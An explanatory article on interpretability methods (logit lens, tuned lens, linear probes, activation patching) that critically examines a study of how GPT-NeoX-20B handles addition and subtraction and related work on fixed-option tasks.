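# Early task recognition and late answer formation in transformer language models

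## How a transformer arrives at a number, and how its layers are read

A large language model takes a piece of text and gives every possible next piece a probability. Almost all are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before producing a prediction. Training on large amounts of text sets the weights in those layers. Nobody specifies what each layer should do, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the layers do by examining the numbers inside a network while it runs.

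Simple arithmetic is a convenient test case because the right answer is never in dispute and a researcher can change one operand or sign while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. When researchers decode each layer as if it were the last, number tokens often gain considerable probability many layers before the correct number becomes the top prediction. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) describes this as the model recognising the task early and generating the correct result late. That description may be right, but the pattern is easy to over-read because "recognising the task" and "having the answer" can each mean several things, and the usual methods do not all measure the same thing.

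### From text to a number

A typical prompt from that study is "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", and the correct continuation is 442.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. In the two models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, every whole number from 0 to 520 has a token of its own, so the short prompt comes to four tokens: 306, +, 136 and =. Each token then gets a vector, which in GPT-2 XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. From here on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In a standard layer an attention step adds its output first and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step adds its output second:

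h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(ℓ) is a token's vector after layer ℓ. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, unroll this sum: the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP steps have added so far. A later layer can still remove something, by adding its opposite.

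Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. It never uses later positions, so the vector at "306" cannot contain anything about the plus sign or 136, however many layers it passes through. The vector at "136" can in principle hold information about both numbers and the plus sign. But the model predicts the answer from the last token, "=", so whatever it works out elsewhere has to reach that position.

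The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It expands the vector into a much larger set of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the original size. An MLP can therefore combine 306 with 136 only after attention has brought both to the same position. Roughly, attention moves information between positions and MLPs transform it. Barez and colleagues describe this as a tendency, using the words "primarily" and "often".

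After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and if the model gets the sum right, 442 has the highest. This output step runs at every position, so the model also predicts what should follow "306" and "+". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool for teaching these methods and found in *PatchLens* that newcomers had trouble with this. For the sum, only the prediction at the last token matters.

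Each run of the network yields one token, so Baeumel and colleagues kept every operand and result at or below 520, a range in which each number is a single token. The whole answer is then one prediction, which a researcher can follow from layer to layer. If the vocabulary instead split 442 into "4" and "42", the prediction at the last token would concern only the "4", which also begins 41 and 499. A high probability for "4" would be weak evidence that the model had done the sum, and predicting the rest of the answer would take a second run with "4" added to the prompt. Results from single-token sums may not transfer to models that write numbers digit by digit, because those models must settle any carry into the leading digit before writing it.

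### Four ways to examine a layer

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The idea is to apply the output step to a vector from the middle of the network, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

logits at layer ℓ = W · Norm(h(ℓ))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, Norm the model's final normalisation, and h(ℓ) the residual stream of the last token after layer ℓ. Softmax again gives probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that reading a layer this way amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, so it shows which token would come out if nothing further happened. A layer's number-token mass is the sum of the probabilities of all number tokens, right and wrong.

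The observation that a model finds the kind of answer early and the answer itself late goes back to that same post. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw something close to nonsense in the early layers, followed by guesses of the right sort of word, then better guesses. For example, after "model with 175", some layers guessed "million", while the text continued with "billion".

The lens can mislead in studies of arithmetic because a middle layer need not store information in the coordinates that the output step reads. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens with the final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B, averaging over many texts, and found that at most layers the two distributions over the vocabulary differed by 4 to 5 bits, a large gap. The lens systematically favoured some tokens. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token. If the lens favoured numerals at some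 layer, number-token mass would look high there even if the model was doing no arithmetic. The natural check is to compare sums with prompts that do not call for a number.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to improve on the logit lens. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b, and apply the logit lens to A·h(ℓ) + b instead of h(ℓ). Training makes the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final one, so the tuned lens measures how much of the final prediction can already be forecast from a given layer. Its forecasts were better than the logit lens's at every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, among other models. But Barez and colleagues warn that a lens trained to match the final output can skip the intermediate steps. If a vector encoded only that the task is addition, the tuned lens might well turn it into a distribution over number tokens, because the answers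 to additions are numbers. The same survey describes a newer Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a small change in the vector on the model's later outputs. It aims to show what the network is computing more than what it will output next.

A linear probe doesn't use the vocabulary. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. For the sum, a researcher would collect last-token vectors from many prompts, label each one "plus" or "minus", fit a simple linear classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. If it does well, the layer contains the sign in a form that a linear classifier can read, which is all the probe tests. A common precaution is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If that probe also does well, it is probably flexible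 enough to fit anything.

Activation patching changes a model's activations, whereas the other methods only read them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "306 − 136 =", and saves its activations, then runs it on a destination prompt, "306 + 136 =", while overwriting one activation with the saved value. If the output moves from 442 towards 170, changing that activation affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the test for other layers and positions. Copying an activation from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when either of two components can supply the sign by itself, because restoring one is enough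 but disabling one changes nothing.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. Swapping activations between them finds the parts of the model that handle the name but misses any part that only registers that the answer should be a country. Likewise, swapping activations between two addition prompts can't show how the model represents addition, because both prompts involve addition.

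### What "recognising the task" can mean

Applied to "306 + 136 =", the phrase has at least three readings.

- The model expects a number. Its layers put probability on number tokens and take it away from words and punctuation. Number-token mass measures this directly.
- The model has identified the operation. Something in the activations at the last token differs between addition and subtraction, whatever the operands. A linear probe can test for this.
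- The model holds the operation in a form that later layers use. Replace that part of the activation with its counterpart from a subtraction, and the later layers subtract. Only an intervention can show this.

Each can be true without the one below it. "306 + 136 =" and "306 − 136 =" both call for a number, so a model can expect a number without distinguishing addition from subtraction. A layer can also contain leftover information about the plus or minus sign that no later step uses.

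A probe for the operation is informative at the last token, whose vector starts as the one for "=" and can receive information about the sign only through attention. A probe at the "+" token can succeed before the first layer runs because the vector there is already the one for "+", so its success shows only that it has detected the input.

In the swap described above, both prompts contain 306 and 136, so an output of 170 is ambiguous. The patched activation may have carried the instruction to subtract, which later layers then executed, or it may have carried the finished result, which later layers passed on. Using different operands in the source prompt distinguishes the two cases. With "400 − 150 =" as the source and "306 + 136 =" as the destination, an output of 170 means that the activation carried the operation and later layers applied it to the destination's operands, while an output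 of 250 means that the activation carried the source's answer.

### What "the answer is there" can mean

A claim that the answer, 442, is present at some layer is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that a probe can read 442 from the activations, that patching the activation changes the output accordingly, or that 442 is the top prediction under the logit lens.

For a sum, a successful linear probe is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has computed the answer. If a layer stores the sizes of 306 and 136 along two directions, a probe trained on sums can add the two readings itself, since a sum is a linear function of its operands. The probe would then find 442 in a layer where the model had not yet added anything. Barez and colleagues raise the general worry that a probe may compute a property from a representation that does not encode it. They discuss this mainly for complex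 probes, but a linear probe is enough for addition.

A probe can also read information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that tells true from false in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the probe's direction down into separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the output in up to 27% of cases. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, compared with 1% for random features. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that some middle-layer vectors influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. It also reports final-layer vectors from which a probe could easily read the count, although they no longer influenced it. Neither experiment concerns arithmetic in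 text, but they show that a probe's accuracy cannot replace a causal test.

Being the top prediction is in one respect the strictest of the three criteria, because the answer has to be in the format the output step uses and beat every other token. The logit lens can therefore show the answer later than the model computes it, as it does for the three-digit sums in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025). If the correct number appears at layer 40, that doesn't establish that the model computes the sum at layer 40.

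### Splitting the probability in two

A small piece of probability theory keeps the kind of answer apart from the answer itself. Since 442 is a number token,

p(correct) = p(number) × p(correct given number)

The left-hand side is the probability a layer gives to 442. On the right, p(number) is the number-token mass, and p(correct given number) is the share of that mass on 442. A researcher can compute all three at every layer with the logit lens.

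The figures below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | p(number) | p(correct) | p(correct given number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0033 |
| Late layer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

At the early layer, almost a third of the probability is on numbers, but 442 has only 0.0033 of the probability on numbers. A uniform guess among the 521 whole numbers from 0 to 520 would give each one 1/521, or 0.0019. The early layer's figure is only slightly higher, and the difference may not come from addition. Ruling out the smaller numbers and guessing uniformly among the remaining 300 would also give 442 a share of 0.0033.

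Between the two layers, the probability of 442 grows 800-fold. Of that increase, p(number) contributes a factor of about 3 and p(correct given number) a factor of about 250. Nearly all of the gain comes from choosing among numbers, which a plot of p(number) alone would not show.

Suppose number-token mass rises from 0.30 to 0.95 while remaining evenly spread over the 521 number tokens. Then 442, 170 and 7 each get a probability of 0.95/521, or about 0.0018. These probabilities could stay the same if the plus sign were changed to a minus, because a layer could produce them from the equals sign and the presence of digits, without any information about the operation. High number-token mass is therefore evidence that the model expects a number, but is not by itself evidence that it has identified addition.

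Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL favours number tokens from its first layer, but it gets only 8% of their small additions right (operands and results up to 99) and none of the larger ones. They think it very unlikely that the early number tokens reflect any understanding of the task, given how little information can have passed between the prompt's tokens by the first layer.

A rise in p(correct given number) is better evidence, but it can occur without the operation having any effect. A layer that encoded both operands but not the sign might split the probability evenly between 442 and 170, which would already give the correct answer a share of 0.5, more than 250 times the blind guess. A model that always added, regardless of the sign, would score perfectly on a test made up only of additions. Showing that the operation has had an effect requires matched prompts that differ only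 in the sign, with the favoured number changing when the sign does.

### Comparing models of different depth

Layer numbers can't be compared directly between models of different depths. Layer 20 is past the middle of a 32-layer model but a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. Researchers usually compare relative depth instead, the layer number divided by the number of layers, which is 0.63 in the first model and 0.25 in the second.

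Comparing layers across papers requires counting them from the same starting point. Baeumel and colleagues number GPT-NeoX-20B's layers from 1 to 44, whereas nostalgebraist numbers GPT-2 XL's 48 layers from 0 to 47. "Layer 11" is therefore the eleventh layer in the first scheme and the twelfth in the second. Both layers are at a relative depth of 0.25 (11/44 and 12/48), but dividing 11 by 48 would give 0.23. An error of one layer hardly matters for a claim about early versus late layers, but it does matter for a claim about neighbouring layers.

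Some evidence suggests that relative depth is a sensible scale for comparing layers across models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained a linear map from each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás et al. conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

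That is one pair of models from one family, and a good match between whole layers does not show that a particular step, such as bringing in the plus sign, happens at the same relative depth in both. Relative depth is precise enough to distinguish an event in the first third of one network from one in the last third of another. A difference of 0.05 between two models probably means nothing, and neither does a larger one if the researchers used a probe on one model and the logit lens on the other.

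## The GPT-NeoX-20B study: number tokens early, the correct number late

Baeumel and colleagues base their conclusion about early recognition and late answers on GPT-NeoX-20B ("NeoX" from here on), a 20-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2022. They ran the same tests on GPT-2 XL for contrast, which is less than a tenth of the size and can hardly add. Their study first appeared at the MathNLP workshop in 2025. It reports the results for each layer in enough detail to check their interpretation, and the results don't support parts of it.

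### The models and the sums

NeoX has 44 layers and represents each token as a vector of 6,144 numbers. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report training it on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, including a set of mathematics problems from DeepMind. NeoX and a smaller relative, GPT-J, consistently did better at arithmetic than GPT-3 and another family of comparable models. Black and colleagues attribute this to the equations in the training data and warn against mistaking it for a better general ability to calculate. Other researchers had found that GPT-J's accuracy on an equation correlates strongly with how often that equation occurs in the Pile, and Black and colleagues saw no reason why NeoX should be different. NeoX may therefore get a sum right because the sum was in its training data, rather than by calculating the answer.

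Every prompt in the study has the same form as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with no worked examples. The prompts are divided into four sets of 500: small additions, large additions, small subtractions and large subtractions. The operands and results go up to 99 in the small sets and 520 in the large sets. Counting zero, only 5,050 different additions have a result of 99 or less, compared with 135,981 for 520 or less. The average small sum has therefore probably come up in training far more often than the average large one.

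Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token after the attention step and after the MLP step in every layer, which gives 88 predictions per prompt in NeoX. The table shows the accuracies alongside the main results from the predictions after the MLP step.

| Problems | Accuracy, NeoX | Accuracy, GPT-2 XL | Where the correct number emerges in NeoX | Where a number becomes NeoX's top prediction |
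|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small additions | 0.97 | 0.08 | from layer 26 | layers 32–34 |
| Large additions | 0.79 | 0.00 | layers 35–40 | layer 44 |
| Small subtractions | 1.00 | 0.06 | layers 25–30 | not reported |
| Large subtractions | 0.95 | 0.00 | layers 35–38 | layer 36 |

### The layer record

In the large additions, number-token mass rises sharply around layer 9, at a relative depth of 0.20. It rises at the same layer in the large subtractions, and the small sets follow a similar pattern. In the large additions, numbers make up only 10 to 40% of the ten most likely tokens from layer 9 to layer 17 and again from layer 30 to layer 43. Their share is apparently lower in between, so the early preference for numbers seems to fade before it returns.

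"Emerges" in the table means that the correct number's probability and rank start to improve markedly. The layer numbers are approximate because they are read off averaged curves. According to the abstract, correct results appear "only in the final layers". This fits the large additions but fits the small ones less well, because their correct number usually ranks first by layers 32 to 34, with ten or more layers left.

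Baeumel and colleagues suggest that easy and hard sums may go through different mechanisms. This would be the case if NeoX recalls many small sums from training but has to calculate most of the large ones. But part of the difference also comes from averaging over every prompt in a set, including those NeoX got wrong. In about 105 large additions, but only about 15 small ones, the correct number was not the top prediction even at the end. Comparing only the correctly solved prompts would be fairer.

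Some of the sudden rise in number predictions at layer 44 could come from a change in the format of the model's vectors rather than from arithmetic. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical structure of a model's vectors drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one. They mapped this drift in Pythia 12B, which shares its architecture and training data with NeoX. In another model, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a probe could read digits of the sum about six layers before the logit lens could. But a change of format can't be the whole explanation, because the same lens easily reads the answers to small additions from about layer 32 of NeoX.

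The authors also measured how far the predicted numbers were from the correct one. After the MLP steps, the error stays large until about layer 35 for additions and 34 for subtractions. After the attention steps, it drops earlier, at layer 28 for additions and at layers 23 and 26 for subtractions. They conclude that the model has a reasonable estimate of the answer's size by then. They may be right, but copying an operand would also reduce the error. For 306 + 136, a random guess between 0 and 520 misses 442 by 194 on average, while repeating 306 misses it by 136. The model's predictions would have to be closer to the correct answer than either operand to show that it had estimated the answer's size.

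### Operands after the attention steps

At layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, between 87% and 99% of the probability is on number tokens after attention, but most of it has moved to non-number tokens after the MLP in the same layer. Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that these spikes are traces of the operands reaching the last token.

One detail of NeoX matters here. In GPT-2 XL, as in the standard layer, the MLP works on a vector to which attention has already added its output. Black and colleagues had NeoX compute both steps in parallel from the same input, for efficiency, and then add up the results. Leaving out normalisation:

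h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h(ℓ−1))

In NeoX, a reading "after attention" therefore measures a partial sum that no part of the model takes as input. The MLP in layer 10 is the first that can respond to what attention adds in layer 9. The spikes may still be traces of operands, since the attention output does enter the residual stream. But when a spike disappears within its own layer, the reason can't be that the layer's MLP has processed the new number.

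In the large additions, the lens shows the first operand as the top prediction after at least one attention step in 49% of prompts, and the second operand in 45%. For both, this happens at about layer 21 on average. Neither operand appears among the top predictions after any MLP step. In 64% of cases where one operand reaches the top, the other never does.

The authors infer from this that NeoX works in a "function-like" manner. To compute 306 + 136, the model would bring 306 to the last token explicitly, as the argument of a function. It would hold 136 there in a form the lens can't read, and transform it step by step into 442. They take this as a sign that the model does more than recall facts.

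The evidence for the hidden operand is that the lens doesn't show it, but the lens often shows neither operand. In the large subtractions, at least one operand reaches the top in 55.2% of prompts. (The paper says "both operands", but the second operand reaches the top in only 32% of prompts, so the figure must count prompts with either.) In the other 224 of the 500 prompts, neither does. NeoX got only about 25 of the 500 wrong, so it must have solved at least 199 or so with no visible operand. In those cases there is no explicit argument for the function to take. The simpler conclusion is that the lens misses many operands that the model uses, in which case one missing operand is weak evidence of how the model treats it.

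The numbers predicted after the MLP steps have little relation to the answer until about layer 35, whereas they might approach it over many layers if 136 were gradually turning into 442. A model that had memorised the answer to 306 + 136 would also need information about both operands, and one of them could just as well appear in the lens. The function-like reading may be right, but these results don't favour it over recall. Baeumel and colleagues leave to future work the experiments that would confirm that the MLPs rely on the operand information.

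### Problems with three operands

To test whether one operand can stay implicit, the researchers gave NeoX 400 longer problems such as "75 + 16 − 48 =", 100 for each combination of plus and minus. They reasoned that if it can, the model should succeed when the lens shows at least two operands and both signs, and fail when it shows fewer.

NeoX's accuracy was 0.12 or less in all four sets. In 62% of prompts the lens showed at most one operand, and in the sets that mix plus and minus it did not show both signs. The study suggests that too little of the input reached the last token.

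The study's numbers leave many failures unexplained. Two or three operands did appear in the other 38% of prompts, or 152 prompts. Since NeoX can have solved at most 48 problems, it failed on at least 104 prompts that met the condition on operands. Missing signs might account for the failures in the mixed sets. But NeoX did no better than 0.12 where both signs were the same, and there a "+" in the lens could stand for one plus sign or two. The premise that the operands need to appear in the lens is also doubtful, because NeoX solves so many two-operand subtractions with neither operand visible. The study does not compare accuracy on prompts with two visible operands to accuracy on prompts with fewer, which would be a direct test.

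*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), by the same three researchers, proposes a different explanation for other models. It studied long additions in Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B and traced the errors to carries. These models appear to settle the leading digit by looking only one digit ahead. That usually works for two operands, but in 147 + 255 the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units, and the models often get the first digit wrong. Such cases are more frequent with more operands.

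Carries are unlikely to be NeoX's main problem. When three numbers are added, the carry into a column is at most 2. Of the 28 possible digit sums in the column to its right, only 8, 9, 18 and 19 leave the carry uncertain. If all 28 sums were equally common and the model picked at random between two values in the uncertain cases, it would get the leading digit right about 93% of the time. Even with errors in other digits, its accuracy would be far above 12%.

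Researchers have found intermediate results of arithmetic problems in the layers of more recent models. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B problems with three single-digit operands, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". Among the 4,401 problems it solved, the intermediate result (here 9) became the top prediction at some layer between 16 and 27 in 63.6% of cases. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, found intermediate results at the last token of Qwen2.5-14B from about layer 31, and in some types of expression the final result replaced them in later layers. Baeumel and colleagues counted operands and signs in NeoX but did not report whether it ever produced the intermediate result, which would be 91 for "75 + 16 − 48 =". If it didn't, NeoX may have had the inputs it needed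 but been unable to carry out two operations in a row.

### Changing the sign at layer 14

In the study's most informative experiment, which doesn't rely on the lens, Baeumel and colleagues paired a base prompt such as "78 + 62 =", whose answer is 140, with a source prompt that differed only in an operand ("78 + 93 =") or the sign ("78 − 62 ="). They copied the attention output at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time, and recorded how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

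Swapping the sign information at layer 14 cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. The authors conclude that attention brings the operands and the operator to the last token in about layers 12 to 19, and that later layers use them.

That is hard to reconcile with their interpretation of the lens readings, which is that the operator arrives much later. They searched for tokens to which the lens gives a high probability after a particular attention step, with an average above 0.5 in more than 80% of prompts. In the large additions, "+" meets this standard at layer 37, with an average probability of 0.99. It does so at layer 36 in the small additions, and "−" does so at layer 30 in both sets of subtractions. But information about the sign already affects the answer through the last token at layer 14, so layer 37 can't be where it first arrives.

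The small additions lead to the same conclusion without any intervention. The correct number usually ranks first by layers 32 to 34, and "+" appears only at layer 36, so NeoX can't have needed that "+" to do the sum. The two also shift by different amounts when the problems get larger. From small to large additions, the correct number emerges about nine layers later and "+" one layer later. From small to large subtractions, the correct number again emerges several layers later, while "−" stays at layer 30.

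It is unclear what the late "+" does, if anything, because other tokens also dominate readings after attention without having an obvious role in the calculation. A line break does so at layer 35 in the large additions. In the large subtractions, "using" does so at layer 39 in 97.8% of prompts, with an average probability of 0.99. At layer 42 or 43, the token is "answ", the beginning of "answer". The authors speculate that it prompts the last MLP to raise the probability of the result, but they did not test this.

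The fall in the probability of 140 after the swap at layer 14 shows that the replaced activation mattered, but the swap could have simply damaged the calculation. A rise in the probability of 16, the answer to 78 − 62, would be better evidence that the later layers had switched to subtracting. Baeumel and colleagues plotted both changes, but the 30% they report in the text is the fall.

Even a clear rise for 16 would not show what the activation carried, because the two prompts share their operands. At layer 14, attention can use information from the position of "62", whose vector may already combine both numbers with the sign. The copied activation could contain an instruction to subtract, a partly computed difference or even 16 itself. A source prompt with different operands, such as "90 − 35 =", would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

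### What the rise at layer 9 is evidence for

Baeumel and colleagues interpret the rise in number-token mass with varying confidence. In the main text, they write that it "could indicate" that the model is beginning to register the numerical nature of the task. In the abstract, they write that models recognise arithmetic tasks early, and in the appendix, that NeoX recognises subtraction at the same time as addition. The claim in the main text is about the kind of answer, while the one in the appendix seems to be about which operation the model has identified.

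The curve supports only the first. It rises around layer 9 whether the prompt contains a plus or a minus, so it can't show which operation the model has identified. NeoX may well distinguish the signs by then, at the last token or elsewhere in the prompt, but finding out would require a different measurement.

GPT-2 XL already prefers numbers at its first layer, which is a reason for caution even about the weaker claim. The authors decline to call this preference understanding, and the model might produce it just by guessing what usually follows an equals sign. That would fit nostalgebraist's observation in *interpreting GPT* that, after one layer of the same model, the vector already resembled the final output more than the input token. NeoX differs in that attention has had eight layers to move information around before number-token mass rises. But NeoX's skill at arithmetic doesn't make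 that mass evidence of arithmetic.

The swap at layer 14 shows, as the lens can't, that information that depends on the sign has reached the last token by that layer in a form that affects the answer. How much earlier it arrived is unknown. A swap at an earlier layer might have little effect even if the information had already arrived, because later attention steps could bring it in again.

These results suggest that NeoX's last token starts to favour numbers around layer 9, for reasons that need not involve the operation. By layer 14 the operation affects the last token, although the lens doesn't show this for another 16 to 23 layers. "Early recognition" is therefore a reasonable description if it means that the model uses some information about the operation in the first third of its layers. The evidence for this is the swap. The paper presents the rise in number-token mass as the evidence,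 but that rise would look much the same if the model were not yet using the operation.

The rise in number tokens at layer 9 may not even show that NeoX is predicting a number. It comes at the same layer as the first of the four attention spikes. If attention is copying information about 306 and 136 to the last token at that point, the lens may decode that information as number tokens, and number-token mass would then reflect which tokens are in the prompt more than what should follow it. This could be tested with prompts that contain numbers but should continue with something else, such as "In May she paid 306, and 136 in", where the next word should be a month. All 2,000 of the study's two-operand prompts should continue with a number.

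### Two older models and one template

Baeumel and colleagues also use GPT-2 XL to argue that models need a division of labour between attention and the MLPs to be good at arithmetic. In NeoX, attention seems to bring in information and the MLPs to combine it. In GPT-2 XL, the readings after attention and after the MLPs look alike, and operands appear in both. Its predicted numbers get closer to the right size in the middle-to-late layers and then move away from it again. The operands reach the last token, but that isn't enough to solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that the missing division of labour limits the model's arithmetic.

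A comparison of two models can't establish that. NeoX is about thirteen times as large as GPT-2 XL, and its training data included a set of mathematics problems. It also computes attention and MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 XL computes them in sequence. This difference alone could change how a reading taken between the two steps relates to one taken after both. To isolate the effect of arithmetic skill, one could compare models with the same architecture that differ in how well they add, such as earlier and later checkpoints of NeoX, which Black and colleagues released at intervals of 1,000 training steps.

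Both models are also old (GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and NeoX from 2022), and the authors leave open whether their findings hold for newer models, or for word problems and other natural language. The single template is a more immediate limitation, because "Please calculate" signals a calculation before the first operand appears. Some of the early preference for numbers could come from the word "calculate", and the study can't separate its effect from that of the operands, the sign or the equals sign. A simple extension would be to remove or replace one of these at a time.

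The layer-by-layer results would be easy to recheck, because Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts a tuned lens already trained for NeoX's layers. Running the large additions through it would show whether the final prediction really can't be identified as a number before layer 44, or whether the logit lens failed to detect it in earlier layers.

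## Settling the kind of answer before the answer

In an addition problem, the probability on number tokens is hard to interpret because the operands are numbers too. Tasks with a few fixed answers partly avoid this problem. The answer to a multiple-choice question is A, B, C or D, and the tone of a film review can be labeled "positive" or "negative". A researcher can track every candidate answer through the layers, or rename the candidates without changing the question. In several such tasks, the valid answers gain probability as a group before the model's final answer pulls ahead of the others. It is less clear how far this reflects the order of the model's computation.

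### Frequent words in the first layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the way language models form predictions as "guess-then-refine". They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of that text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only about a third of the time at the last. About 80% of these first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the hundred most frequent, it changed almost every time.

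Their explanation is that the first layers have brought in little context, so a common word is the best guess. This guess is sometimes right. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The early guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so if a layer contained nothing useful, the best it could do would be to predict the average output, in which common tokens rank highest. A reading of "the" could therefore mean either that the layer favours "the" or that it contains nothing the lens can use. By contrast, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the early readings of the logit lens, which has no trained part. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the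 logit lens's known trouble with early layers, which is plausible but doesn't show that the tuned lens is right.

They ran two checks. First, they compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the average in the model's final output, and the two matched. But a lens that had learned only the average would also pass this test. Second, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B, reducing the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This is better evidence, since the retraining rewarded the lens much less for defaulting to "the", though it covers only one token in one model. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) raises the related worry that the tuned lens is too strong a probe and may produce false "intermediate predictions". A simple further check would be to give the lens the same averaged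 vector for every prompt and see how many of the guesses remain.

In newer models, too, the final prediction usually becomes the top-ranked token late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) tested six, including gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, and in most of them the predicted token settled near the final layer. How late it seems to settle depends on the lens, though. In an example from *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), which checked every fourth layer of the 32-layer OLMo3-7B, the logit lens gives the final token from layer 24 on, the Jacobian lens from layer 20 and the paper's own method from layer 16.

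### Collecting the options, then choosing

An early guess of "the" gives no information about the kind of answer, so Gupta and colleagues used four tasks with fixed options, including MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and SST, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. The researchers again used the tuned lens to record the average rank of every valid option at each layer.

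All the valid options climbed to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, then competed with each other in the second half. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter on MMLU kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the review task, "positive" led on average until the last layer, regardless of the review. We would expect such a default if the layers had identified the valid options but not yet selected one.

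To test this without a lens, they used activation patching between the two tasks:

1. Run the model on a review prompt and save the last token's vector after some layer.
2. Run it on an MMLU question and, after the same layer, overwrite the last token's vector with the saved one. Every other position still holds the vectors of the MMLU prompt.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and record whether the output is one of the letters A to D, one of the two sentiment labels, or something else.
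4. Repeat this for each layer.

When researchers replaced the last token's vector in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, because the remaining attention steps could collect the letters from the rest of the MMLU prompt. When they replaced it in a layer beyond a transition point, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". By then, the vector determined the kind of answer, and the later layers did not correct it.

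This is stronger evidence than the ranks, because the model's own later layers, not a trained lens, turn the vector into an answer.

The two methods mostly agree. Using the lens, Gupta and colleagues defined the transition as the first layer where the top four tokens are exactly A, B, C and D, or the top two are exactly "positive" and "negative". That layer predicted well where the patched output would switch in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but it was too late in Llama3-8B. Around the transition, that model's top tokens for reviews included "neutral", which was not an option. For MMLU, they included three of the four letters, while the fourth was sometimes missing or in lower case. Llama3-8B seems to have narrowed its output to sentiment words or letters well before its top tokens matched the exact list of options.

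However, the patching test doesn't show that the choice comes after the options. A vector from a late enough layer contains the finished answer to the review prompt, which is enough to make the output a sentiment label. To tell whether the vector carried the choice or only the set of options, one would need to check whether the patched answer matches the particular review. A vector with only the options would produce "positive" or "negative" regardless of the review. Gupta and colleagues report only which set the answer belonged to, so the claim about order still rests on the lens.

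The two tasks also require different operations, judging a review and answering an exam question, so the copied vector might carry "judge the tone" as well as "answer with one of these two words". In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) kept the operation the same and varied only the kind of answer, pairing names with foods in one set of prompts and with sports in the other. Kim measured the summed probability of 50 food words, the counterpart of number-token mass. Copying the output of a late MLP from a food prompt into a sport prompt shifted the prediction towards food in every trial.

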